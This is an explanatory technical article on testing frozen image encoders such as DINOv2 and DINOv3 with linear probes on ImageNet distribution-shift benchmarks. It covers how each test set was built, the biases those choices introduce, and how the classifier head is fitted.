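# Testing frozen image encoders on distribution-shift benchmarks

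## What the measurement does, and why the encoder is frozen

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. These numbers are called the image's *features*, or its *representation*, and a given encoder produces the same number of features for every image. For DINOv3, a family of encoders that Meta published in 2025, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists 384 features for the small version and 4,096 for the largest, which has 7 billion weights, the adjustable values inside a network. Pretraining sets the weights by running the network on a large collection of images. Afterward, images with similar content tend to get similar features.

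A second, much smaller component, the *classifier head*, turns the encoder's features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The classes usually come from ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Researchers mostly report *top-1 accuracy*, the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class matches the label.

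High accuracy on the validation photographs is weak evidence about other pictures, because those photographs come from the same source as the training ones. So developers also test pretrained encoders on other kinds of images. They *freeze* the encoder, meaning that they stop changing its weights, and fit a simple head on its features for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Then they run the encoder and head, both unchanged, on images that are corrupted, redrawn, newly collected or chosen for their difficulty, and publish the accuracies as the encoder's robustness.

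### What shifts

Write *x* for an image and *y* for its label. A source of data is then a joint probability distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each image turning up with each label. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the p(x, y) behind the training images and the p(x, y) behind the test images. Since p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y | x), and also p(y) · p(x | y), one can say where the difference sits:

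- *Covariate shift*: p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same.
- *Label shift*: p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. The images change, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates label shift with a medical example. The training data contain equal numbers of healthy and infected people, while the test data come from the general population, where infection is rarer but looks the same as in the training data.

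ImageNet robustness test sets are meant to measure covariate shift. Some also introduce label shift because they cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the scoring has to account for that.

People easily confuse this measurement with adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over distortions that nobody tailored to the classifier. An adversarial attack instead tests the worst case by looking for the small change to an image that most harms one particular classifier. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines out-of-distribution detection as flagging inputs that differ from the training data. Here, every test image belongs to a known class, and the head has to predict that class.

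### One sketch, start to finish

A test image might be a pencil drawing of a toucan from ImageNet-Sketch, which has roughly 50 sketches for each of its 1,000 classes, according to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026).

Work starts well before the drawing appears. The researcher runs the ImageNet training photographs, on average some 1,280 per class, through the frozen encoder *f* and obtains a feature vector z = f(x) for each. Next comes the head. Its commonest form is the *linear probe*, a single layer that computes

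s = Wz + b

where W is a table of numbers with one row per class, b holds one offset per class, and s is the resulting list of 1,000 scores. With 4,096 features the probe has 4,096 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 4,097,000 adjustable values, less than a thousandth of the 7 billion in the encoder. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) sets out the usual fitting procedure. An optimiser adjusts W and b to reduce the softmax cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the labelled class pulls ahead of the other 999, and the encoder's weights stay as they were.

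The researcher then resizes the drawing, passes it through the same encoder, multiplies the new feature vector by the same W, adds the same b and picks the class with the highest score. The image counts as correct if that class is "toucan". The prediction may well be wrong. If the toucan row of W relies heavily on features that respond to the bill's colours, those features will be near zero for a pencil drawing, and some other large-beaked bird will score highest.

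The score is the percentage of all the sketches that the model classifies correctly. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest DINOv3 model scores 88.4% on the ordinary validation photographs and 71.3% on the sketches, a drop of 17 points with the same encoder and the same head.

Researchers use the shifted test sets only for evaluation, not for training or tuning. Siméoni and colleagues train their heads on the ImageNet training images, use the validation images to choose settings such as the learning rate, and then evaluate the best head on the other sets. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), the report on the previous generation of Meta's encoders, likewise evaluates its best linear head on the shifted sets without changing it. If someone chose the learning rate by trying it out on sketches, the sketch score would partly measure how well the head had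 been tuned to sketches, but the test is meant to show how it performs without that tuning.

Choosing settings on the validation photographs slightly inflates the ordinary accuracy. Both Meta papers therefore also report accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs, and on ImageNet-ReaL, which has revised labels.

### Why freeze it

Freezing the encoder needs a justification because the obvious alternative, *fine-tuning*, gives higher accuracy. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder on ImageNet, together with the head. When Oquab and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.5%.

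One reason to test these encoders frozen is that people use them that way. A classifier, a depth estimator and an image search can all use the features from a single pass through the network, and Siméoni and colleagues stress the computation this saves, particularly on small devices. Fine-tuning on ImageNet changes the encoder, so the robustness of the fine-tuned version would be of limited interest to someone who plans to run the original.

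Freezing the encoder also saves compute. Running the encoder takes most of the compute, but with frozen weights the same image always gives the same features, so they can be stored and reused. *CanViT* (2026) describes doing this for DINOv3, fitting the probe on stored feature vectors without rerunning the encoder or reloading images. Meta had released an ImageNet head only for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the CanViT team could fit its own for five smaller ones. Each shifted test set then requires one encoder pass over its images and no further training.

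For interpreting the scores, the most important reason to freeze the encoder is that it makes differences between encoders easier to attribute. If two frozen encoders get the same kind of head, fitted on the same photographs by the same recipe, a difference in their scores should come from their features. Oquab and colleagues used this to compare pretraining data. They trained one architecture for the same number of steps on different image collections and probed the results. With ImageNet-22k, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k, the model reached 85.9% on ordinary validation images and 73.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong. With a random sample of web images, it reached 83.3% and 59.4%. The gap was under 3 points on the ordinary photographs and 14 points on the difficult ones. Since the architecture, training length and probing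 procedure were the same, the pretraining images probably explain these gaps.

Fine-tuning the whole network could have hidden part of that gap or added to it. Even with the encoder frozen, the gap isn't purely a measure of the encoder's features, because a linear probe can only use what a weighted sum can extract from them. Oquab and colleagues concede that the classes may not be linearly separable, but they chose a linear head for simplicity and so that others could reproduce the evaluation.

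### From trained classifiers to frozen features

The practice began with complete classifiers rather than separate encoders. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, fog, compression and so on) at five levels of severity to the ImageNet validation images. They tested networks trained entirely on ImageNet labels. Newer networks made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images. But the extra errors caused by corruption had hardly decreased between AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and the much more accurate ResNets, so robustness in that sense had improved little. Hendrycks and Dietterich also specified that networks should be tested on ImageNet-C but not trained on it.

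A year later Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, applied the same kind of test to frozen features. Their method, ReLIC, is *self-supervised*, meaning it pretrains an encoder on images without labels. They froze the encoder, fitted a linear head on clean ImageNet photographs and tested on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, origami figures, cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

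The results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. ImageNet-C scores are error rates relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. A standard classifier trained with labels scored 76.7, ReLIC with the same architecture scored 76.4, and a ReLIC variant with a modified training set-up scored 70.8. SimCLR, an earlier self-supervised method, did much worse at 87.5. On ImageNet-R, the standard classifier got 63.9% of the images wrong and the best version of ReLIC got 76.2% wrong. Frozen self-supervised features could match the standard classifier on noise and fog, but they were well behind on art. The comparison is also not quite equal, because labels were used to train every weight of the standard classifier but only the last layer of the others.

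Mitrovic and colleagues also departed from the rule against tuning. ImageNet-C includes four corruptions outside the main 15, such as speckle noise and spatter, and they used these to choose the head's learning rate, batch size and number of training rounds from 72 combinations. The departure is mild because they didn't use any of the images they reported on to make the choice, but it still gave their heads an advantage over heads tuned on clean photographs.

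In 2023 the DINOv2 paper gave the test its own table, with four shifted sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch. The paper warned that most robustness figures in the literature came from networks fine-tuned end to end, so a frozen encoder's score isn't directly comparable with them. In its results, the largest DINOv2 model and OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on web images with captions, scored almost the same on ordinary validation photographs (86.5% and 86.2%) but differed widely on two of the shifted sets. DINOv2 led on ImageNet-A by 75.9% to 63.8% and trailed on ImageNet-R by 78.8% to 87.8%.

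Two years later, Siméoni and colleagues added ObjectNet, another set of deliberately difficult photographs, and compared nine frozen encoders using the same procedure. The encoders' ordinary accuracies range only from 84.8% to 89.3%, while their ImageNet-A accuracies range from 56.5% to 89.0%. Since ordinary accuracy differs so little between encoders, it isn't surprising that developers began regularly reporting results on the shifted sets when presenting a new encoder.

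### Out of which distribution?

Papers usually describe these test sets as "out-of-distribution". For the complete classifiers of 2019 the phrase was clear enough: they had trained on ImageNet photographs, and the test images were something else. It stayed fairly clear for ReLIC, because Mitrovic and colleagues pretrained the encoder on the same ImageNet photographs that they used for the head. (Even there the pretraining recipe randomly blurred and recoloured the images, so blur was not entirely new to the encoder.)

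With DINOv2, the head is still trained on ImageNet photographs, but the encoder is trained on 142 million pictures, most of which Oquab and colleagues retrieved from a pool of 1.2 billion web images. They removed near-copies of benchmark test images from that pool, which would exclude the toucan drawing itself but not other drawings of toucans.

In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each stage of training its own distribution and call an input out-of-distribution *with respect to a stage*. A sketch is then out-of-distribution for the stage that fitted the head but may well be ordinary for the stage that pretrained the encoder. Often nobody outside the developer can check this because, as they point out, pretraining data are frequently visible only in part or not at all.

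This could affect the scores a lot. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise and blur as ImageNet-C. They argue that web-trained models may do well on the older test sets because their training images are closer to the test images, not because they cope better with new ones. Such pretraining does not break the 2019 protocol. Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers add any other training sets, but wanted them to state whether they had trained on the corruptions. This is hard to state honestly for an encoder pretrained on a web crawl.

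So for a frozen encoder, we can safely take "out-of-distribution" to mean only "unlike the photographs that trained the head". DINOv3 could score 71.3% on sketches because the features it learned from photographs transfer to drawings, or because its pretraining data included many drawings. The distinction matters little to someone who just needs a classifier for drawings, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the encoder will do on a kind of image that was absent from its pretraining data.

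## Choosing the shifted test sets

Whoever builds a shifted test set decides where to look for images and which to discard. Those decisions can change a score by more than ten points, so it helps to know them before interpreting an encoder's results. Papers on frozen encoders mostly use six sets, all with ImageNet class labels.

| Set | Images | ImageNet classes | Source | Difference from ImageNet photographs |
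|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 3,750,000 (50,000 photographs × 15 corruptions × 5 severities) | 1,000 | ImageNet validation images, altered by software | Image quality only |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 per version | 1,000 | Flickr | Ideally none; in practice, how recognisable the objects are |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Mostly Flickr | Medium, texture and style, mixed |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images | Colour, texture and medium |
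| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Difficulty for one older network |
| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 show ImageNet classes | 113 | Photographs taken to order in people's homes | Pose, background and viewpoint, mixed |

### ImageNet-C and its successors

ImageNet-C comes closest to a controlled experiment. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran software over the validation photographs, so every corrupted image has a clean twin with the same object, framing and label. If accuracy is lower on the corrupted copies, the corruption is the reason. The 15 corruptions fall into four families:

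- noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

Severity ranges from barely noticeable to nearly unrecognisable. Where possible, the software adds random variation, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example. The four extra corruptions intended for tuning are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, one from each family.

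The file format matters a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) cites measurements by Ford and colleagues in which models did worse on these files than on the same corruptions applied in memory. Using the files is still better, as their makers advise, because scores on freshly generated corruptions aren't comparable with the published ones.

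*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) contains one of the earliest complaints about ImageNet-C, that it has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation. Josip Djolonga and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2020 with SI-Score, which they built by pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds and varying the object's size, position and rotation separately. This shows which factor lowers accuracy, though a pasted object doesn't look quite like a photographed one.

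Another worry is whether software blur resembles real blur. To check, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and found that results on artificial and real blur correlate. ImageNet-C also treats a photograph as flat, so its defocus blurs near and far objects alike. For ImageNet-3DCC (2022), Oğuzhan Fatih Kar and colleagues estimated the depth of each scene so that fog thickens with distance and blur depends on where the camera focuses.

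For frozen encoders, the more serious problem is that pretraining may already include the test corruptions. Most pretraining recipes use *augmentation*, which alters training images at random, and some of these alterations resemble the test corruptions. To address this, Eric Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar in 2021. They chose ten corruptions whose measured effects on a network's features differ greatly from those of the ImageNet-C corruptions, and found that several augmentation methods helped much less on the new set. LAION-C, the 2025 set from Li and colleagues, uses six distortions designed to be unusual even in a web-scale collection. An encoder that does well on ImageNet-C but badly on either of these sets has probably learned to handle particular corruptions rather than corruption in general.

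### ImageNetV2 and the annotators' votes

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted a new test set with no shift. They went back to Flickr for photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as ImageNet's. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then viewed the candidates in grids of 48 and selected the images that contained the target class. At least ten workers saw each image. The researchers call the fraction who selected it the image's *selection frequency*.

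They built three versions from this pool, each with ten images per class, and reviewed them by hand to remove wrong labels. The accuracy changes below are relative to the original validation set and averaged over the classifiers they tested. The original validation set had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy |
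|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Imitate the validation set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of ImageNetV2 version changes accuracy by 14 points, about the full range among the study's convolutional networks, excluding AlexNet and its close equivalents. "ImageNetV2" in a paper usually refers to MatchedFrequency, but the paper should name the version.

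Accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the version meant to match the original. That is too much to be random variation, which with 10,000 images amounts to about one point either way. Years of overfitting to the old validation images are also an unlikely cause, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that classifiers are surprisingly sensitive to such a small change.

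Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the votes. Suppose eight of ten workers select a photograph. If it came straight from a Flickr search, where many candidates are poor, it's quite likely a mediocre image that got more votes than usual by chance. An image with the same votes from ImageNet, which had already discarded poor candidates, is more likely a good one that got fewer than usual. Matching images by their votes therefore pairs good ImageNet photographs with somewhat worse new ones.

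Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. Let the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and let those of ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β). If *n* workers vote on each image, the new set's distribution is

p_new = n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the weight on the Flickr distribution is 4/14, so about 29% of the new set is effectively unfiltered search results. Collecting more votes reduces this share but cannot eliminate it.

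Engstrom and colleagues then checked the real data by having 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they could not account for 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop.

A large drop on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is fragile. The set is still useful for comparing encoders, since they are all tested on the same images. Selection frequency is also an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for a classifier. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of a photograph with several objects. Nearly every worker will agree that it contains the labelled object, but a classifier that must give a single answer may reasonably name another.

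### Drawings, toys and tattoos

ImageNet's annotators were originally instructed to accept only photographs, a rule that ImageNet-R reverses. To build it, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "origami", "graffiti", "embroidery", "plush object" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct images, and graduate students then removed wrong labels and images showing more than one class.

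ImageNet-R is limited to 200 classes, partly to avoid distinctions that nobody can make reliably, such as between a cartoon Norwich terrier and a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The supply of images also played a role, because people make more pictures of strawberries than of radiators. ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network, misclassifies 63.9% of the renditions but only 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes.

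That gap is very large, but it reflects several changes at once. A plush toy has the wrong texture but keeps the object's colours and solid shape, while a tattoo may lose all three. The share of each medium depends largely on what Flickr returned, so an ImageNet-R score is an average over a somewhat arbitrary mixture.

ImageNet-Sketch makes a narrower change. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it to test whether networks rely on local details such as fur texture instead of overall shape. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name, restricted the search to black and white, took the first 100 results per class and deleted the bad ones by hand. AlexNet got only 12% of the sketches right, and some of its errors were consistent with relying on local details, such as labelling an Afghan hound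 a mop with 73% confidence.

For classes with fewer than 50 usable images, Wang and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies to the sketch collection. It therefore has fewer than 50,000 different drawings, and an encoder that fails on one drawing may fail on its copies too. The ImageNet-R team took line drawings from this collection but excluded mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, whose images Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly.

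ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R overlap because of this borrowing. An average that includes both counts some drawings twice, and similar results on both are weaker confirmation than they seem. ImageNet-Sketch is the better choice for questions about shape without colour, or when all 1,000 classes matter. ImageNet-R is more varied and was checked more carefully.

### ImageNet-A and the network that chose it

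ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, but "hard" has a particular meaning here. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 classes and filtered them with two ResNet-50 networks. One had been fine-tuned on the 200 classes, and the other kept its original 1,000-class head but could choose only among the 200. The filter worked like this:

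1. Run both networks on ten crops of each image, and delete the image if any crop gets the right answer.
2. Delete it if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx.
4. Select clear, correctly labelled images by hand from what remains.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. The ResNet filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those.

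ImageNet-A keeps only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a model's score estimates the probability that it is right given that ResNet-50 was wrong. Suppose a ResNet-50 and two newer models each classify 80% of an unfiltered pool correctly. The first new model fails on exactly the same images as the ResNet-50, while the second model's errors are independent of the ResNet-50's. On the filtered set, the first scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Real models fall somewhere in between, and their ImageNet-A scores depend both on their accuracy and on how much their errors differ from a ResNet-50's.

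Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this objection by showing that networks that took no part in the filtering also do badly on the images. DenseNet-121 gets about 2% right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on ordinary photographs of the same classes. They take this as a sign of shared weaknesses, such as predicting "shovel" from snow or "hummingbird" from a feeder. That seems right for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but the result is weaker evidence about vision transformers pretrained on different images, which may make different errors. So part of the rise from 2% for DenseNet-121 to 75.9% for DINOv2 is probably because DINOv2 shares fewer of the ResNet-50's particular failures, and we can't tell from the score alone how large that part is.

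The highest achievable score is also uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right. The best encoder in the DINOv3 comparison already reached 89.0%, so a further gain of a point or two could come from guessing the label that the dataset's makers preferred. In 2024, Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to build ImageNet-D, a set of generated images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. They kept images that several existing models misclassified, so the images are harder, but the set still depends on which models were used to select them.

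### ObjectNet's instructions

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues decided in advance what to vary and accepted whatever difficulty resulted. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, telling them which kind of object to use and giving them randomly chosen rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes their aim of testing "specific manipulations" rather than making images "that are difficult for arbitrary reasons".

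Classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse on the 113 shared classes. Those classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes explains little of the drop.

The random instructions break the usual link between an object and its setting. A teapot no longer tends to stand upright on a table, so an encoder gains little by recognising the table. However, pose, background and viewpoint change together, and home photographs may differ from Flickr ones in other ways, so the overall drop in accuracy can't show which change caused it. Barbu and colleagues annotated every image with its instructions, so researchers can break accuracy down by pose or viewpoint, which is more informative than the overall number. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) isolates pose further with ObjectPose, a set of images of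 rotated 3D objects.

Researchers disagree about how cluttered the pictures are. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as largely centred and unobstructed, and consider the set easier than ImageNet in that respect. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that their evaluation has a major flaw because they ran classifiers on whole scenes with several objects rather than on the individual objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) agrees that ObjectNet shows several objects where ImageNet often shows a single isolated one, and adds that ObjectNet objects vary more in scale and occlusion. Clutter matters because a frozen encoder may represent a teapot and the rest of the kitchen equally well, and the head may then classify the wrong object. The set is still useful, since people's own photographs are cluttered too, but a low score may reflect clutter as much as unusual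 poses.

Two papers can report ObjectNet accuracy on different images if they handle ambiguous class names differently. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* excludes nine ObjectNet classes from its evaluation because each could match more than one ImageNet class.

ObjectNet's licence forbids using the images to tune any model's parameters, which rules out fitting a head on them. Each image also has a thin red border so that people can spot it if it turns up in a training set. The evaluation code has to remove this border before testing, but sources disagree on its width: Barbu and colleagues give one pixel, and the dataset's Hugging Face page gives two.

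### Wrong labels, and new labels for old images

Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that even the ordinary ImageNet validation set has wrong labels for at least 6% of its images, or about 3,000. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each of those images, all with the same wrong label.

*ImageNet-ReaL* is an attempt to correct ImageNet's validation labels. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new judgements on the validation images and allowed several labels per image. They obtained valid labels for 46,837 of the 50,000 images, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the image's labels. Since the photographs are the same, ReaL isn't a distribution shift and doesn't belong in a robustness average. It shows how much of an encoder's ordinary error comes from bad or incomplete labels. An encoder that gains on the original labels but not on ReaL may just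 be learning the original annotators' habits.

Label errors are potentially worse in the shifted sets, especially where a filter keeps only the images that a network misclassifies. A photograph of a damselfly tagged "dragonfly" will tend to pass the ImageNet-A filter, because a network that correctly recognises the damselfly is marked wrong. If, for illustration, 2% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had wrong tags and all of those passed, they would make up 1,628 of the 8,925 survivors, or 18%. The manual check at the end is therefore essential. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues had graduate students memorise the classes for this check, and avoided classes that often appear together, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". The students' estimated accuracy of 90% suggests that label problems affect at most about a tenth of the final set.

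When an encoder scores close to the maximum on a difficult test set, most of its remaining errors may come from mistakes in the dataset, so it's worth looking at a hundred of them before describing them as failures.

### Why ImageNet-O doesn't belong in the average

ImageNet-O comes from the same paper as ImageNet-A and often appears beside it in lists of robustness benchmarks, but it tests whether a model is unsure, as it should be, about images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected its 2,000 images from the larger ImageNet-22k, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1k class.

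The proper score is the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which measures how well a model's confidence separates these anomalies from ordinary images. Top-1 accuracy is meaningless here because none of the available answers is right.

Descriptions of ImageNet-O vary, which can obscure this. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) describes it as 200 categories from ImageNet-22k that are missing from ImageNet-1k. In the original paper, the 200 classes are ordinary ImageNet-1k classes that define what counts as normal, and the anomalies come from outside ImageNet-1k. The meaning of a top-1 figure for ImageNet-O therefore depends on what the evaluation counted as correct. If it used the classes that the ResNet-50 predicted, higher accuracy means closer agreement with the ResNet-50's mistakes.

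Pretraining adds a further complication. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22k, and some frozen encoders are.

### Matching the set to the question

None of the six common sets separates the effects of country, year and camera. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built one that does, StreetView StoreFronts, from photographs of 20 kinds of business. The training images come from North America in 2019, and each shifted test set changes one attribute. Error rates roughly doubled for French shops but hardly changed for older cameras or earlier years. The set has its own classes and training images, so testing an encoder on it requires training a new head. It is also hard to reuse because the images can be kept for only 30 days. Their DeepFashion Remixed similarly varies the size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom of clothing.

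| Question | Suitable set | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does ordinary accuracy carry over to fresh photographs? | ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | Most of the drop comes from how the set was built |
| How much does poor image quality hurt? | ImageNet-C | Pretraining may include similar corruptions |
| Does the encoder cope with *unfamiliar* corruptions? | ImageNet-C-bar or LAION-C | Fewer published scores to compare with |
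| Can it recognise shapes without colour or texture? | ImageNet-Sketch | Contains flipped and rotated copies |
| Can it recognise art, toys and cartoons? | ImageNet-R | Shares drawings with ImageNet-Sketch |
| Can it recognise household objects in odd positions? | ObjectNet | Clutter, and ambiguous class matches |
| Does size, position or rotation cause the errors? | SI-Score | Pasted objects look artificial |
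| Does it succeed where older networks failed? | ImageNet-A | Favours models unlike a ResNet-50 |
| Are the remaining ordinary errors really errors? | ImageNet-ReaL | Not a distribution shift |
| Does it work in another country? | A purpose-built set with its own head | No common ImageNet set isolates this |

For a general-purpose comparison of encoders, four sets are enough to start with. ImageNetV2 comes first because it closely resembles the validation set, so an encoder that does unusually badly on it probably has a badly chosen head or a bug. ImageNet-C is the only common set with an uncorrupted version of every image. ImageNet-R covers changes of medium and has better-checked labels than ImageNet-Sketch. ObjectNet covers pose and background, and its images weren't chosen based on classifiers' mistakes.

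ImageNet-A is worth adding as a fifth test set because many papers report it, but it shouldn't be used to decide between encoders with similar results. LAION-C would be more informative to add for encoders pretrained on web images.

ImageNet-C takes up nearly all the computing time because it has 3.75 million images, while the other four sets have about 66,000 usable images in total. A researcher without enough computing time for the full set could run all 75 corrupted versions of a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation photographs. This cuts the work by 90% and still measures average accuracy to within about a percentage point, which is precise enough to choose between encoders but not to report alongside published ImageNet-C scores.

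## Fitting the classifier on frozen features

Small differences in how researchers train the head change the results. For the large version of DINOv2 with a linear head, Oquab and colleagues report 86.3% on the ordinary validation images. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.4% for the same frozen encoder, also with a linear head. This 0.9-point difference is as large as the gap between DINOv3 and the best encoder in the DINOv3 paper's comparison.

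### The loss, and what it does to the weights

For a training photograph with features *z* and label *y*, the softmax function turns the linear probe's scores, s = Wz + b, into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The cross-entropy loss for this photograph is −log p_y. It is 0.69 if the head gives the correct class a probability of 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. Fitting the probe means looking for the W and b that minimise the average loss over all N training photographs, often with a small penalty on large weights called *weight decay*:

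L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_{y_i} + (λ/2)‖W‖²

Because the encoder is frozen, every z is a constant, so L is a convex function of W and b. The optimiser therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it might in fine-tuning. But in practice training stops after a fixed number of updates, usually before reaching the minimum, so the step size still affects the final W and b.

The gradient explains much of the classifier's later behavior on shifted images. One photograph contributes (p_k − 1)z to the gradient for row w_k of W if k is the correct class, and p_k z if it isn't. Each update therefore adds or subtracts multiples of training feature vectors. Apart from weight decay, training changes W only along directions in which the training photographs have features, and slowly where those features are small.

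### A full run with DINOv3's settings

Siméoni and colleagues fit their ImageNet heads as follows:

1. Cut a random rectangle from each training photograph and resize it to the encoder's input size.
2. Run the frozen encoder and keep one vector, the final *class token*, after layer normalisation.
3. Compute the loss on a batch of 1,024 photographs and update W and b by stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, so that each update carries over 90% of the previous one.
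4. Continue for 10 epochs (passes through the training set), which comes to about 12,500 updates.
5. Do this for 15 learning rates between 0.0001 and 5, each with a weight decay of 0 and of 0.00001. This gives 30 heads.
6. Measure all 30 on the ImageNet validation images and keep the best.
7. Run that head, unchanged, on every shifted test set.

The range of learning rates is wide because encoders differ in the scale of their features. If one encoder's features are ten times as large as another's, the same learning rate changes its scores a hundred times as fast. A single fixed rate would favour encoders whose feature scale suited it.

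Trying many settings takes little extra compute, because Oquab and colleagues run the encoder once per batch and pass its output to all the heads, each of which does only one matrix multiplication. The random cropping in step 1 accounts for most of the compute, since each new crop gives new features and ten epochs need 12.8 million encoder passes.

An alternative that takes less compute is to store the features of one fixed crop per photograph. With 4,096 four-byte features each, the training set takes up about 21 GB. A standard logistic-regression solver can then run almost to the minimum of the loss, as Siméoni and colleagues do for twelve smaller datasets, and there's no learning rate to choose. But the head is then trained on each object at only one size and position. Random crops plausibly help on sets such as ObjectNet, where objects vary more in scale than in ImageNet.

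Crops and mirror images are fairly harmless additions to the head's training, but with blur, noise or contrast changes, ImageNet-C would test corruptions included in that training. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests how much this can matter, though its results are for full networks. A network trained with an augmentation recipe called AugReg got 66.5% on ImageNet-C, compared with 63.0% for one pretrained on two billion captioned web images. The AugReg network was 12 points behind on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The paper attributes its lead on ImageNet-C to the recipe, which includes changes of brightness and contrast.

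### Which vectors to give the head

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector for each, called a patch token. Most vision transformers also compute a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the squares. DINOv3's protocol uses only the class token from the last layer.

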